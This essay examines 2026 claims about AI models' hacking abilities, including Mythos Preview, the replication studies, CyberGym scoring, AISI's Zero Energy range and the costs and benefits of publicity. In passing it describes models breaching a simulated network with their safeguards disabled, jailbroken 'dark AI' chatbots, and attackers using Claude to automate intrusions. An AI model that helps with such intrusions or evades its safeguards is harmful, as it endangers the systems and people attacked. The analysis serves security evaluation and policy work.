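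curl is an unusual case, though. It is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and it does far less than a browser or an operating system, which leaves fewer places for flaws to hide. A short list could mean that Mythos Preview was no better than earlier tools or that those tools had left little to find. The result is weak evidence about the model's ability, but better evidence about what a well-maintained project can expect to gain from another scan.

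Epoch concluded that the main practical advance in finding flaws was probably that the model raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. The curl maintainers and Cloudflare, another participant, both said it raised few false alarms. Four of the five reports on curl were wrong, so its maintainers must have meant a small number of false alarms, not a small share. Skill at building exploits helps reduce false alarms, because a working attack confirms that the flaw is real.

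### The attempts to reproduce Anthropic's findings

The most cited challenge came from AISLE, a company that sells AI-based vulnerability detection. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that AISLE gave eight models the code behind some of Anthropic's published examples. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens, far less than Mythos Preview. One small model also worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic had singled out as especially subtle, and another got part of the way.

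But AISLE had given the models the vulnerable function, often with a hint. For OpenBSD, AISLE told them to consider what happens when a counter passes its maximum and starts again from zero, which is close to naming the flaw. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview the whole program and a general request to find a vulnerability. Anthropic ran the OpenBSD search about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and also found several dozen other problems.

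A model that spots a flaw when shown the right function may still be useless for searching a large program, because it may also report flaws in many sound functions. In an online discussion titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter counted 12 false alarms in the 18 cases where AISLE's models should have found nothing. At that rate, a program with 10,000 sound functions would produce more than 6,000 false alarms. The sample is small, and a good search system could filter out many of the false alarms, but someone still has to build that filter and show that it works.

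AISLE tried to answer this objection in a follow-up. *System Over Model* reports running small models over an entire codebase instead of hand-picked snippets. The models found the FreeBSD flaw again in repeated tests, along with new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is much better evidence than the first study provided. However, AISLE did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw this way, and the FreeBSD flaw is the easier of the two. It is a common type of memory error that Anthropic itself had called relatively straightforward.

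Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, ran a test closer to Anthropic's conditions. Its *Needles and haystacks* gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the file that contained each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, with eight attempts per model. This was still easier than searching a whole program, because the wording implied that the file had a flaw. None of the models correctly identified the OpenBSD or FreeBSD flaw. Qwen 3.6-plus, a Chinese model, came closest on the OpenBSD flaw. It picked out the right function in all eight attempts but named it as the main problem only once.

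A third company, Vidoc Security, got a different result with two of the same models. In its test, *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 reviewed code in small pieces under a standard procedure. Vidoc concluded that public models already had the abilities Anthropic was pointing to. It said the models reproduced the findings or got "meaningful traction" on them, which is a weaker claim than the title makes, since a model can make progress on a flaw without finding it. Even so, the contrast with Semgrep suggests that the procedure around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. Anthropic also used its own procedure, which may account for some of what people credited to Mythos Preview.

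All of these companies also knew a flaw was there and could recognise the right answer, an advantage Anthropic lacked. Wiblin made the related point that other models might have been able to find the OpenBSD flaw, but nobody had found it in 27 years. The replications are good evidence that cheaper models can do part of the work, but much weaker evidence that they would have made the original discoveries.

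Semgrep later compared more models on their ability to find a flaw that lets a website's users open other people's records by changing a number in a request. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos Preview 15th of 17 setups by the share of known flaws found, behind an older Claude model and a freely available one that cost $4.29 a run. Semgrep acknowledged that it had scored Mythos by a different method from the others, and that Mythos had been running inside an Anthropic product set up to look for many kinds of flaw. The ranking therefore shows little about the model's overall skill, but a company that mainly worries about this type of flaw might still save a lot of money by testing the cheaper models first.

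The sceptics had commercial reasons to make these arguments. AISLE's product combines several models, so the company benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* uses the company's study to make that case. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, by its chief scientist, Fort, counts three published FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. Semgrep included its own product in the later comparison. On the other side, many of the companies that praised Mythos Preview had early access to it, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against the attacks it warned about. Excluding every source with an interest in the outcome would leave very little evidence, so it makes more sense to look at what each company gave its models and what it counted as success.

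### OpenAI's lead on CyberGym

OpenAI's claim to have passed Anthropic in June rested partly on CyberGym, where GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. CyberGym is a public benchmark with a public leaderboard, though some press reports wrongly called it an internal OpenAI test. Each of its 1,507 tasks describes a past vulnerability, and the model has to write an input that crashes the affected program but not the repaired version. Crashing both would mean the model had hit some other flaw.

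A difference of 1.8 percentage points could easily be chance. The usual yardstick is the standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary from sample to sample. If the two models' runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.856 × 0.144 / 1,507 + 0.838 × 0.162 / 1,507) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points. OpenAI's lead is about 1.4 times that. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this wide about 17% of the time.

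But both models took the same test, so a paired comparison would be better. It uses only the tasks that one model solved and the other didn't. GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead by about 27 tasks. If there were 100 such tasks, the standard error would be about 10 (the square root of 100), and a lead of 27 would be fairly strong evidence that the models really differ. If there were 400, the standard error would be about 20, and the lead would again be weak evidence. The number of such tasks can't be calculated from the two percentages alone.

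Even a real difference might not mean much, because Epoch considers CyberGym essentially saturated. About 5% of the task descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, so the highest fair score is near 95%. Epoch suspects the real maximum is even lower, because the instructions don't make clear that the model must use the described flaw. According to Anthropic, the best models crash the program more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts. Many of the failures under the official scoring are therefore probably crashes through the wrong flaw. OpenAI's lead might partly reflect how the two models interpret those instructions.

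CyberGym scores also depend on the software around the model. TrendAI, a security vendor that competes on the benchmark, said that nearly a third of its successes involved no AI and that leading entrants combine three to seven models. AISI warned more generally in May that "no single benchmark result should be read as a precise measure of AI capability", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

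OpenAI had gone further and called GPT-5.5-Cyber the most capable single model for finding and patching software flaws. CyberGym tests neither skill, since the model is given a description of the flaw and only has to trigger a crash. The benchmark shows that both companies' models were very good at reproducing known flaws, but OpenAI needed other evidence for its broader claim.

### Zero Energy and the Critical rating

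The strongest outside support for a developer's claim came in December and concerned OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, had said that the model could find unknown flaws and develop new exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore rated Astra Critical. Until then, AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, had been a weakly defended network, which made it a poor test of such a claim.

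AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from SpecterOps, modelled as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, the company's offices, administrators and researchers have separate systems, internal traffic is encrypted or signed, administrators have a dedicated machine, and individual computers have automatic protection. AISI did not plant a route through the network. The model began on a machine with a network connection but no login details, and had to obtain the scrambled form of the main administrator password for the research systems.

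| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs solved | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time per solution | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost per solution | $168 | $429 | – |

Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

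Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is still far clearer than the gaps developers had been quoting from The Last Ones, which were only a few completed attempts. AISI also observed the Astra models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges. This behavior is better evidence than a score alone for OpenAI's description of a model that can devise new attacks.

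Some conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network to spot odd activity and lock the models out. AISI had also disabled a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. This may have helped the models obtain passwords.

The most serious problem was a misconfigured router, which let the models make their traffic look as if it came from inside the network. They could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside. AISI described this as a position of "assumed compromise". The models still had to get from there to administrator control without login details, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do it. But the test is much weaker evidence of whether a model could have got in from outside.

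According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the results. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed to solve the range, might do so with more time, more computing power or a different setup. Its failures therefore don't prove that it lacks the ability.

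Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the network's design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It also saw no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But it thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

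Zero Energy tested only part of what OpenAI meant by Critical. OpenAI explained in August that a model can reach that level by producing working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems. A test on one simulated network can't show that ability. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, provided some evidence on real software. It reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra had found and exploited several unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. Astra solved none of the challenges that Irregular classed as Elite. Irregular withheld the details because some of the flaws may still need fixing, so readers have to trust its account for now. Together, the two tests make OpenAI's rating look justified, though neither establishes how many well-protected systems Astra could defeat.

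### Accurate, overstated and unchecked claims

Developers were most accurate when they described what a model could do on a specific kind of task. Anthropic was right about the jump in exploit-building ability, and a difficult test by a government institute supported OpenAI's description of Astra, even though the institute had expected the opposite result. In both cases, the evidence is strongest for models working without safeguards and against no active defenders, the same conditions the developers used in most of their own tests.

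Developers' claims about their lead over competitors held up less well. In April, Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar skill. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. By August, the freely downloadable Kimi K3 had also finished it once in ten attempts, according to NIST, the American standards agency. In September, OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had led by a wide margin in the spring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the training data may have contained information about the benchmark's flaws, so the company also used a newer set of 20 flaws. Even allowing for that, Anthropic's estimate looks too long. OpenAI's model did score higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, as the company claimed in June, but that was weak evidence that its model was the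 best at finding and patching flaws.

Commentators often went further than the companies. In April, Wiblin described Mythos Preview as an AI that could break into almost any computer on Earth. He later withdrew the line, noting that finding serious flaws in a system is different from combining enough of them to get in, and that iPhones are especially hard to attack. Some sceptics simplified in the opposite direction. The security expert Schneier wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models, but did not mention in that passage how much help the models had received. In December, Infosecurity Magazine reported that tests on Zero Energy had shown the Astra models to be far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. But AISI had tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and had not yet tried other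 companies' models on Zero Energy, so the magazine was comparing results from two different networks.

The largest counts of flaws were the hardest to check. When Anthropic announced that it had found thousands of serious flaws, outsiders could not confirm it. Nor could they confirm OpenAI's later claim to have found more than 400 in an unnamed operating system. As the fixes come out, Anthropic's hashes will let people check what it knew in April. Even then, a count can mislead because it doesn't show how much money went into the search or how many of the same flaws a cheaper model would have found.

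## Does the publicity help defenders or attackers more?

A developer that announces a new hacking skill tells defenders and attackers at the same time. Defenders may prepare sooner as a result, but attackers may also learn what is worth trying. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how fast each side can act.

### The case for a loud announcement

One argument for publicity is that security teams can't apply for a tool they have never heard of. This applies better to OpenAI's trusted-access programme, which OpenAI wanted thousands of defenders to join, than to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic picked its own partners and planned no general release, so most readers of the April announcement couldn't use the model.

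Defenders who get such tools can use them well. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British pilot schemes used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. An NCSC official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* said the government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

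A well-publicised warning may also help organisations that don't use AI models. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from the American think tank IAPS, cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations in industrial technology, the kind used to control power grids and water treatment. 48% said a lack of staff or expertise kept them from patching (installing a software maker's fixes), and 47% cited the downtime. Engineers probably know about these problems already, but managers approve extra staff and shutdowns, and they may notice front-page news when they would ignore a technical bulletin.

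There is little evidence that the warnings changed anyone's behaviour. In April the British government wrote an open letter to business leaders about AI-driven attacks, recommending the Cyber Essentials security certificate and the NCSC's free Early Warning service (reported by the trade body techUK in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*). In November the NCSC reported that certifications had risen by almost 20% in a year and enrolment in Early Warning by 52% (techUK, *NCSC Annual Review*). The publicity may have contributed to both rises, but certifications were already growing, and the severe attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 had given British firms another reason to sign up.

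### What prompted the official warnings

Within three days of the Mythos Preview launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the big Wall Street banks to an emergency meeting. A Fortune headline of 10 April attributed the meeting to the AI that had found 27-year-old flaws. Anthropic's own claim about the model almost certainly prompted the meeting, since outsiders had barely begun to test it.

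The headline appeared beside Nolan's (2026) article *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, which cites an Axios report that Anthropic had privately warned US officials at least a month earlier. So part of the government knew in early March, but the meeting seems to have happened only after the public knew too. Anthropic may have briefed different officials, or the officials may have needed the month to check the details. Even so, the timing is some of the better evidence that publicity can get people to act when a private briefing doesn't.

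Other governments reacted to a mixture of claims and tests. New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, said in *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* that Anthropic's report had prompted its advice. The British open letter followed Anthropic's announcement, but by then AISI had tested Mythos Preview and found it substantially better at attacking than any earlier model. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, linked to AISI's evaluation in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, a letter signed by Black and sent to operators of essential services.

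The June warning is harder to trace to a single cause. On the 22nd, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance) wrote in a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), that advanced models would exceed the industry's expectations and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". NDTV noted that they named no company or model. Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that part of the reason for the statement was that much cheaper Chinese and Japanese models had caught up faster than the agencies expected. By that account, neither a launch post nor a single published test prompted the statement, although Anthropic and OpenAI had done a lot to make the subject familiar.

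An independent test clearly prompted the NCSC's advice in December. After AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, told organisations to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and to take old systems offline if they couldn't scan, patch or monitor them properly. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but he thought it had become more urgent.

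In April, the British government recommended the same steps as for ordinary attacks, and New Zealand's agency said that effective security controls were still the best defence. So the developers' publicity led governments to issue warnings sooner but did not change their advice. Governments might have issued similar warnings later without it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint advice with the NCSC, was online by 1 April, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

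### Attention hazard

The main argument against publicity comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. One type is the attention hazard, where drawing attention to a potent idea increases the risk even if the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search through many options for a good one, and anyone who points to a promising option shortens the search. For example, if a country's public discussion of defence concentrates on viral attacks, an enemy may conclude that viruses are a better weapon to work on than conventional explosives.

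Bostrom distinguishes this from an idea hazard, where a general idea creates a risk even without detailed instructions. Showing that something is possible is sometimes enough to help an imitator. Once one country has shown that a nuclear bomb works, for example, other countries know that an attempt to build one could succeed.

Anthropic's publicity carried some of both risks. The company withheld the details of unfixed flaws, but readers still learned that a general request was enough for the model to find the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and roughly what the search cost. A well-equipped imitator could use this information as a rough method and budget for a similar search.

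However, the news may have surprised few of the people able to use it. IAPS notes that an AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 before Mythos Preview appeared. Bostrom is right that repeating a known idea can still be dangerous, but how dangerous depends on how many capable attackers weren't already paying attention, and hostile intelligence services probably were.

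Bostrom also warns that clumsy secrecy often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. A developer that shared a powerful model with 50 organisations and refused to say why would invite that inference. Bostrom set out only to catalogue the hazards of sharing information, and left open how common they are and how they compare with the benefits. His argument gives a reason to look for harm from the announcements, but it doesn't show that they have caused any.

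### Whether attackers responded

There is no good public evidence that criminals or hostile states changed their plans because of a developer's announcement. The most detailed evidence about ordinary criminals comes from a study that co-author Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh presented at a London conference in 2026.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having an AI write a program from plain-language requests). They kept the 97,895 matching discussion threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic. Two researchers then read about 3,200 closely, and one of the two read more than 20,000 further discussions.

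Collier said at the conference that most forum members lacked the basic technical skills to use AI tools effectively for crime, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*. Beginners got more out of ready-made attack scripts. The people who benefited from AI could usually program already, and mostly used chatbots for routine work they would once have done with a search engine. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new vulnerability. AI made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams.

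The forums give some support to the first half of Bostrom's argument. Members followed press reports about AI and crime, speculated about them at length, and asked for free access to "dark AI" products, which sellers advertised as chatbots without safeguards. But this interest rarely made them more capable. The apparent makers of one much-publicised product complained about the media coverage and admitted that the product was only an unrestricted chatbot, no better than a version of ChatGPT tricked into ignoring its rules. Such tricks were also getting harder to find, and by late 2024 they usually stopped working within a week.

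Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026, three months after the Mythos Preview launch. Many more members were using Claude for ordinary programming, but that rise began in January, before the launch, and legitimate software companies saw a similar rise. The researchers still found no major disruption of hacking.

This is much more reassuring about publicity than about the models. Forum members could read about Mythos Preview but couldn't use it, so the study can't show what a beginner would do with a model that needs little guidance. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), one researcher with early access said that Mythos found more flaws from weaker instructions than earlier models did. If that continues, attackers' lack of skill will protect fewer victims. The study also covers only open forums,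 so it misses closed criminal groups and government hackers, who are best placed to act on an announcement.

Reported incidents fill part of this gap. IAPS describes Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used Claude in 2025 to automate 80 to 90% of an operation, and a single attacker who reportedly used AI in early 2026 to break into nine Mexican government organisations and take hundreds of millions of citizens' records. These cases show that some attackers gain far more from AI than the typical forum member does, but both began before the April publicity, so it can't have inspired them.

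On 11 May, five weeks after the Mythos Preview launch, Google reported the first known case of a major crime group using AI to discover an unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale. Insurance Journal does not report a link between the launch and the case. In November the NCSC said that Russian hackers were adapting and retraining openly available models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The hackers may have done this because they had read about American models, or for other reasons. Outsiders rarely learn why an attacker chose a tool, so the lack of evidence linking the announcements to these cases is only a weak reason to think that the announcements had no effect.

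### Patching speed against copying speed

Publicity favours defenders if they can use the warning before attackers gain a similar skill, and if they install each fix before someone exploits the flaw it repairs. The available figures suggest that many organisations are too slow to do either.

| What has to happen | Reported time |
|---|---|
| A rival's model finishes AISI's range The Last Ones | Same month as Mythos Preview (GPT-5.5) |
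| A freely downloadable model finishes it | About four months (Kimi K3, once in ten attempts) |
| Attackers exploit a flaw after its disclosure | 20 hours on average, as of April 2026 |
| Industrial operators install patches | Every three months or less often, in most sectors |

Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to 18 months, and IAPS estimated in the spring that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones. The lead was shorter on this one test. One success in ten doesn't make Kimi K3 as capable as Mythos Preview, but anyone can download it, and its developer can't withdraw it. The Five Eyes agencies' talk of "months" looks reasonable in hindsight. CyberScoop had interpreted their statement as predicting that such skills would be widely available within the year, whatever restrictions the companies imposed.

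The short gap doesn't show that publicity made copying faster. OpenAI was already preparing a model that might match Mythos Preview when Anthropic made its announcement, according to Nolan.

Four months is little time for an organisation that patches every three months. It might install one round of updates, or two if the first is due early in that period, and each round can include only fixes that software makers have already written. It also leaves each flaw open for about six weeks on average after the fix comes out. The patching figure comes from a 2024 survey, so some operators may have sped up since, but only 15% were then patching monthly or more often.

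The 20-hour figure probably overstates how much faster attackers have become. IAPS took it from a public tracker, which put the average at 2.3 years in 2018 and 23 days in 2025. The tracker covers 3,529 flaws with known exploits, so it leaves out the many that nobody has exploited. If it groups flaws by year of disclosure, its recent averages will also be too short, because a flaw disclosed in early 2026 and first attacked in 2028 isn't in the data yet. Even so, attackers can take much longer than 20 hours and still beat an organisation that patches quarterly.

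The Five Eyes agencies gave the same reason for urgency. ASD, Australia's signals intelligence agency, explained in its *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. The agencies told organisations to patch faster, expose fewer systems to the internet and use AI in their own defence, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*.

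But defenders can't automate as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if an AI tool crashes a server, while a hospital may have to cancel operations if a tool crashes one of its own. Dave Chismon of the NCSC called this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* and said that automated defence might struggle to keep up. Finding more flaws doesn't solve the problem either. The researcher with early access to Mythos Preview said that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle for months, if not years, and that the hard part was checking, ranking and fixing them without breaking anything.

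Attackers also learn from each published fix that older versions of the software have a flaw. A surge in discoveries helps companies that install updates the same day, but leaves those that wait until the next quarter with more known holes in their systems. The 2026 announcements, and the searching they encouraged, therefore probably mainly benefited organisations that were already well run. According to techUK, the NCSC warned in its annual review that poorly secured organisations were falling further behind those that defend themselves with AI.

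### Would a private warning have been enough?

A private warning works about as well as a public one for fixing particular flaws. A software maker needs an accurate report and time to act on it, and gains nothing from other people knowing about the report. The three flaws that Anthropic described in April had all been fixed before the announcement, as a result of private reports rather than publicity.

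A private warning is much less useful to the people who have to install the fixes, because millions of machines may run the same program and no developer has a list of their owners. The developer also chooses who receives the warning. IAPS observed that Project Glasswing seemed to leave out the big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, and that many volunteers who maintain free software lack the money to run such a model. A public announcement at least lets these groups know they should ask for help. Some security experts told Nolan that Anthropic should have gone further and released the model to every defender, although doing so would also have given attackers access.

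Anthropic could have briefed software makers first and left the public warning to government agencies. The Five Eyes agencies issued their warning without naming a product, and the NCSC's December advice included caveats that launch posts tend to omit. Leaving the warning to governments would have kept most of the benefit to defenders, but it would have been slower, since governments had known about Mythos Preview for a month before the banks were called in. A warning from the developer can be worth making for that reason, but the developer only has to say what attackers may soon be able to do, roughly when, and what to fix first. It can leave out that its model beat another company's on CyberGym, because that doesn't help a hospital decide whether to patch every week instead of every quarter.

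## What does a developer gain and lose by advertising danger?

In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing" and compared it to selling bomb shelters. He was accusing Anthropic of frightening people with its own model and then charging them for protection. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he had a reason to say this, but others made the same criticism.

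David Sacks, an investor who heads President Trump's council of technology advisers, said that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics". Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, joked at a conference about the company's "marketing schtick" of drawing cute cartoons about products supposedly too dangerous for people to use. Both men also accept that the threat from AI hacking is real, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. An accurate warning can still be a sales pitch, so the outside tests that confirmed Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits don't disprove their complaint.

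Altman has often talked about danger himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. This history makes it awkward for Altman to accuse Anthropic, but he could still be right.

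### Customers, prices and investors

Demand is the best-documented gain. Companies around the world clamoured for Mythos after Anthropic warned how much it could help hackers, according to *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. Anthropic announced about 50 participants in April, and by June about 200 organisations had access. In *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*, Waters pointed out that software companies without access were at a disadvantage if their rivals could call their products "Mythos-vetted". Restricted access puts that pressure on companies whatever the reason for the restriction.

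The publicity's effect on revenue is harder to measure. Mint reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic announced this on 6 April, the day before it launched Mythos Preview, so the launch can't explain that growth. Any growth after April might have continued the same trend.

The prices are mixed evidence. In April Anthropic planned to charge five times as much for Mythos Preview as for its Opus models. In June it released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had filters that blocked most hacking requests, and Claude Mythos 5, for selected organisations, had some of those safeguards lifted. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, roughly double the price of the company's other public models (Jacobs, *Anthropic launches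 powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted*). The price multiple had therefore fallen from five to about two in nine weeks.

Anthropic also charged nothing extra for the version that could hack. It may have wanted to keep prices simple or give defenders cheap access. But if customers paid a premium in June, it was for a model that was better at most things, and nothing in the price list suggests they paid more for the dangerous skill.

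Anthropic also had investors to impress. By mid-June it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed confidentially for an IPO, its first public sale of shares. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, seemed to have this in mind when she wrote that some things mattered more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation", as quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The timing fits her suspicion, but Anthropic had more than tripled its revenue in just over three months and would have attracted investors without a frightening model.

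Many investors worry that AI models will become interchangeable, so that developers have to compete on price and earn little. Waters suggested that a model with a mystique, which most customers can't get, helps to counter that worry. This plausibly explains why the publicity would help Anthropic's valuation, though nobody has shown that it did.

### Recruits and regulation

The effect on recruitment is even less certain. When OpenAI warned about GPT-2 in 2019, it also told readers that it was hiring. Some engineers presumably want to work on the most powerful models, while others may prefer not to build something that its maker calls dangerous. There seems to be no public evidence on which group is larger.

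In October 2025, well before Mythos, Sacks had accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Herrera and Nolan (2026) recall in *The week that changed AI*. Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve a company's own interests, for example by supporting requirements that smaller competitors can't afford to meet.

Anthropic used its own model as an argument for regulation. On 10 June Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of AI models for four kinds of risk, including hacking and biological weapons. He described Mythos as the "emblematic example" of the threat that advanced models pose to national security, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026).

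The motive is an inference. Compulsory testing would probably be a lighter burden for a company worth nearly a trillion dollars than for a start-up, but a company that believed its own warnings would ask for the same rules. Two days after the essay, when the government blocked two of its models, Anthropic repeated that governments should have the power to stop unsafe releases. This is modest evidence of sincerity, but Anthropic gave up little by saying so, because it also argued in that statement that the government had used its power badly.

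### Is withholding a model a costly signal?

The obvious reply to Altman is that a company interested only in money wouldn't refuse to sell its best product to most of its customers. If that is right, the refusal is a costly signal, meaning an act that is believable because it would not pay someone whose claim was false. Whether it is right depends on how three amounts compare:

- R is the revenue the developer loses by withholding the model.
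- B is the value of the publicity it gains.
- L is the loss it expects from misuse if it releases a model that is truly dangerous. This includes lawsuits, damage to its reputation and harm to other people, as far as the developer cares about them.

A truthful developer, whose model really is dangerous, gains B and avoids L by withholding it, so it withholds when B + L > R. A bluffer, whose model is harmless, has no L to avoid and withholds only when B > R. Withholding therefore tells outsiders something only when

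B < R < B + L.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the scale. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5. At $30 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $5.2 billion in that time. If a general release in April had added 10% to sales, R would be about $500 million. Suppose also that B is $200 million and L is $600 million. These two figures and the 10% are invented to show how the model works.

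| Revenue lost by withholding (R) | Truthful developer | Bluffer | What outsiders learn from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Withholds | Withholds | Nothing |
| $500 million | Withholds | Releases | The model is dangerous |
| $1 billion | Releases | Releases | Neither would withhold |

When R is $500 million, Anthropic's defenders are right, because a bluffer would lose $300 million by withholding its model. When R is $1 billion, even a developer that knows its model is dangerous makes more by selling it than by withholding it, so a general release is no evidence that a model is safe. A developer that expects others to pay for any misuse has a smaller L, so selling a dangerous model becomes more profitable than withholding it at a lower R.

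Restricting access to Mythos Preview lost Anthropic less revenue than withholding it completely would have, because it planned to charge the selected organisations, which included some of the world's largest technology companies. The programme's $100 million in usage credits probably cost Anthropic less than that, since computing normally costs a developer less than the list price. The credits also served as a free trial for customers who would later have to pay.

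### How scarce computing weakens the signal

R is smaller if a developer lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone who wants its models. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* explains that the main problem for big cloud companies is opportunity cost, because capacity they give to one use is unavailable for another. A developer whose chips are already busy has the same problem. If releasing a new model would bring in $500 million but displace $400 million of other work, withholding it costs only $100 million. With the figures above, a bluffer would then withhold too, so outsiders would learn nothing from the decision to withhold.

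There is good evidence that Anthropic was short of computing capacity in the spring. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) reports that claude.ai, Anthropic's main website for users, had been available 98.73% of the time over 90 days, or about 27 hours of downtime. In early April Anthropic also stopped customers from using their subscriptions with outside agent software, which can use far more computing than a person typing questions. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Waters that Anthropic couldn't have met the demand for Mythos without restricting the model. Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI gave its investors a similar explanation, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its rival look short of chips.

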